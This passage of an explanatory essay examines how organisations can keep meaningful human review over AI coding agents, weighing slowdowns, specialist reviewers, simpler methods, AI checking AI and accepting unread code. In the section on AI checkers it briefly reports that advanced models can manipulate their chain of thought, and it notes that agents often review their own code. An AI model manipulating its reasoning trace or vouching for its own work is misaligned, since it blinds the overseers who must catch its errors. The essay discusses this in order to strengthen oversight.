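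Some of the evidence comes from experienced developers supervising agents, who assumed that an agent would do what its plan said and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Other studies found that chatbot users treated fluent writing or citations as signs of accuracy and preferred models that agreed with them. The falls in performance among doctors and programmers after AI help stopped also fit the argument. But much of the evidence comes from chatbots, essay writing and self-reports, and nobody has yet observed the predicted training loop from start to finish.

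Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections:

- People will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for someone to evaluate, whereas an agent acts and needs someone to follow a plan while it is under way. They add that agents are improving too fast for people to adjust. The first reply is convincing. The second is harder to accept given Chen and Stratton's finding that reviewers spent longer on each change, although that study didn't measure skill.
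- Better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They agree that these help, but a tired person may not read them, and an explanation can increase trust in a wrong answer. Software also can't fix shifts that are too long.
- Well-aligned AI won't need overseers. They reply that nobody has shown this, and that training on human ratings can't be relied on to produce such AI if the people giving the ratings have stopped paying attention.

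They recommend breaks, rotation between tasks, regular work without AI, and reviewers who don't benefit from an approval. Managers could also watch for review times that fall while the approval rate stays the same, though Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is workplace surveillance and that employers could misuse the data. These measures also take time away from reviewing. If the reviewer in the example spent one day in five working without AI, average coverage would fall from 8% to 6.4%.

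### Slowing the work

An organisation in this position has five main options, which it can combine:

| Response | What it could mean for the 200 changes |
|---|---|
| Slow the work | The agents submit 16 changes a day |
| Divide it among specialists | Thirteen reviewers each learn one part of the system |
| Require simpler methods | At 10 minutes a change, one reviewer covers 48, or 24% |
| Use AI to check AI | An AI reads all 200 and picks 16 for the reviewer |
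| Accept it without understanding | Nobody studies the other 184 |

Slowing down could mean giving up 92% of the output, but much of that output may be worth little. In the firms Chen and Stratton studied, lines of code rose by 44% after agents arrived, while completed tasks rose by only about 14%. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found a moderate increase in new apps across four marketplaces, but no increase in overall app use. A company that held back its least useful changes might therefore lose little today.

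Slow review could hold back more software output in the future, however. Chen and Stratton's model predicts that output will rise by 58% by 2031 if review continues at its present pace, and by 341% if review speeds up as much as coding. These figures come from a simulation, but Woodruff expects numbers like these to put managers under pressure to weaken review.

AI developers who argue for slowing down do so on safety grounds. Fortune (2026) reported in July that more than 1,200 employees of leading labs had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that becomes necessary. In *How to pace the US frontier*, AI Futures Project favours a legal limit on risk, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, with independent assessors to enforce it. The group concedes this would be hard to do competently, and nobody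 has a reliable way to measure such a risk.

A lab that slows down alone may just lose its lead, a problem discussed in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic expects that it would slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It thinks a pause by one lab would achieve much less, and that labs could hide training runs far more easily than countries can hide missile silos.

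### Specialists and simpler methods

Thirteen reviewers could together understand all 200 changes if each did nothing else. Companies already divide the work to some extent. In Chen and Stratton's data, people who already knew the code did 83% of reviews. Newman and colleagues found that 30% of the developers they asked about this had narrowed the range of code they review. Bodkin and colleagues also accept divided knowledge, since a team can pass an audit if its members together cover the subject.

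New specialists take time to train, so hiring won't help immediately. When a specialist leaves, the company may have nobody left who understands their area. Bodkin and colleagues would let others keep changing an important system, but would require them to show within about two months that they understand it.

Specialists can also miss problems that arise between their areas. Thirteen parts have 78 possible pairs, and each reviewer may know only one part. A developer told Newman and colleagues about an AI-written change that fixed the intended problem but would have disrupted how almost everyone viewed their email. The team realised this only after accepting the change. Someone therefore has to understand how the parts fit together, even if they know each part less well than a specialist does.

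An organisation can also make the work easier to understand. Woodruff argues for generating half as much code, limiting the size of each change, and making people review their own AI-written code before they ask a colleague to. When developers in the survey by Newman and colleagues picked the two most helpful of 14 ways to improve reviewing, they most often chose a review by the submitter. This was their opinion, and nobody measured whether such reviews reduced errors.

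Splitting a large change into pieces is an easy way to meet a size limit, but it makes the overall change harder to understand, even though each piece is clear. Simpler methods may also perform worse, just as OpenAI's model lost some accuracy when OpenAI trained it to produce easily checked solutions. That loss may be worth accepting for a payment system, but a company racing its competitors will be reluctant to accept it everywhere.

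### AI assistants that check other AIs

An AI reviewer can read all 200 changes, and its findings can be much easier to check than the code. It might take hours to find an input that crashes a program, but anyone can confirm it by running the program once. Anthropic has an AI reviewer read every proposed change to its code. The company estimates that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. That is useful because those bugs had escaped its earlier checks, but the reviewer would still have missed the rest.

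In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 78% of respondents thought AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and 68% thought it had made them faster. But reviewers who used AI reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who didn't. Overloaded reviewers may be more likely to turn to AI, so this doesn't show that AI slows them down. More worryingly, 54% said AI comments missed some important issues at least half the time, and 46% said that at least half the time they worried their own review was inadequate after relying on AI.

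The checker should also differ from the system it checks. Suppose one AI reviewer misses 100 of 1,000 flawed changes. If a second reviewer makes unrelated mistakes and misses a tenth of those, ten get through. If the second is the same model as the first, it may miss nearly all 100. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports that 47% of 377 engineers and managers said their organisations rely on agents to review code those agents wrote. A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey.

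Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks checkers can rely less and less on reading another model's chain of thought, because advanced models can manipulate it and sometimes complete complex tasks without writing one.

An assistant can also help people understand more changes instead of reading the changes for them. Of the developers who described how they used AI in reviews, 79% used it to understand a change or guide their reading. An employer could test this by switching the assistant off after a review and asking the reviewer questions about the change. If the assistant cuts the time per change from 30 minutes to 20 and the answers are as good as before, coverage rises from 8% to 12%.

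### Accepting work that nobody understands

Some companies have chosen to do without human review. Newman and colleagues quote an instruction that the software company StrongDM gives its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." Debian, a free operating system project, is among the organisations that take the opposite view. Its guidelines require a person to review every change.

Accepting work unread causes no problems until something fails and nobody knows the system well enough to repair it, or until the system does harm that nobody notices. Bodkin and colleagues would require human understanding until a developer has strong evidence that a system is safe without it. They mention that the startup Recursive, which wants AI to improve itself and checks the results automatically, acknowledges that doing this safely is an unsolved problem.

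That seems right for AI research but too strict as a general rule. A company can reasonably accept a change to a web page's layout if the change passes automated tests and can be undone within a minute. The company should then record that nobody studied the change, rather than have an employee sign off on it. A signature from someone who spent 2.4 minutes on the code would only make the company think it had a safeguard.

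The organisation in the example could therefore sort its 200 changes by how much harm they could do and how easily it could reverse them. Each day, the reviewer would study the 14 most dangerous and spend the remaining hour on two chosen at random from the rest. Over 30 working days, the reviewer would check 60 random changes, enough for a 95% chance of finding a sorting mistake that affects 5% of the changes, provided the reviewer can recognise it. If more than 14 changes a day could do serious harm, the organisation has to train more reviewers or hold back the extra changes until someone understands them.
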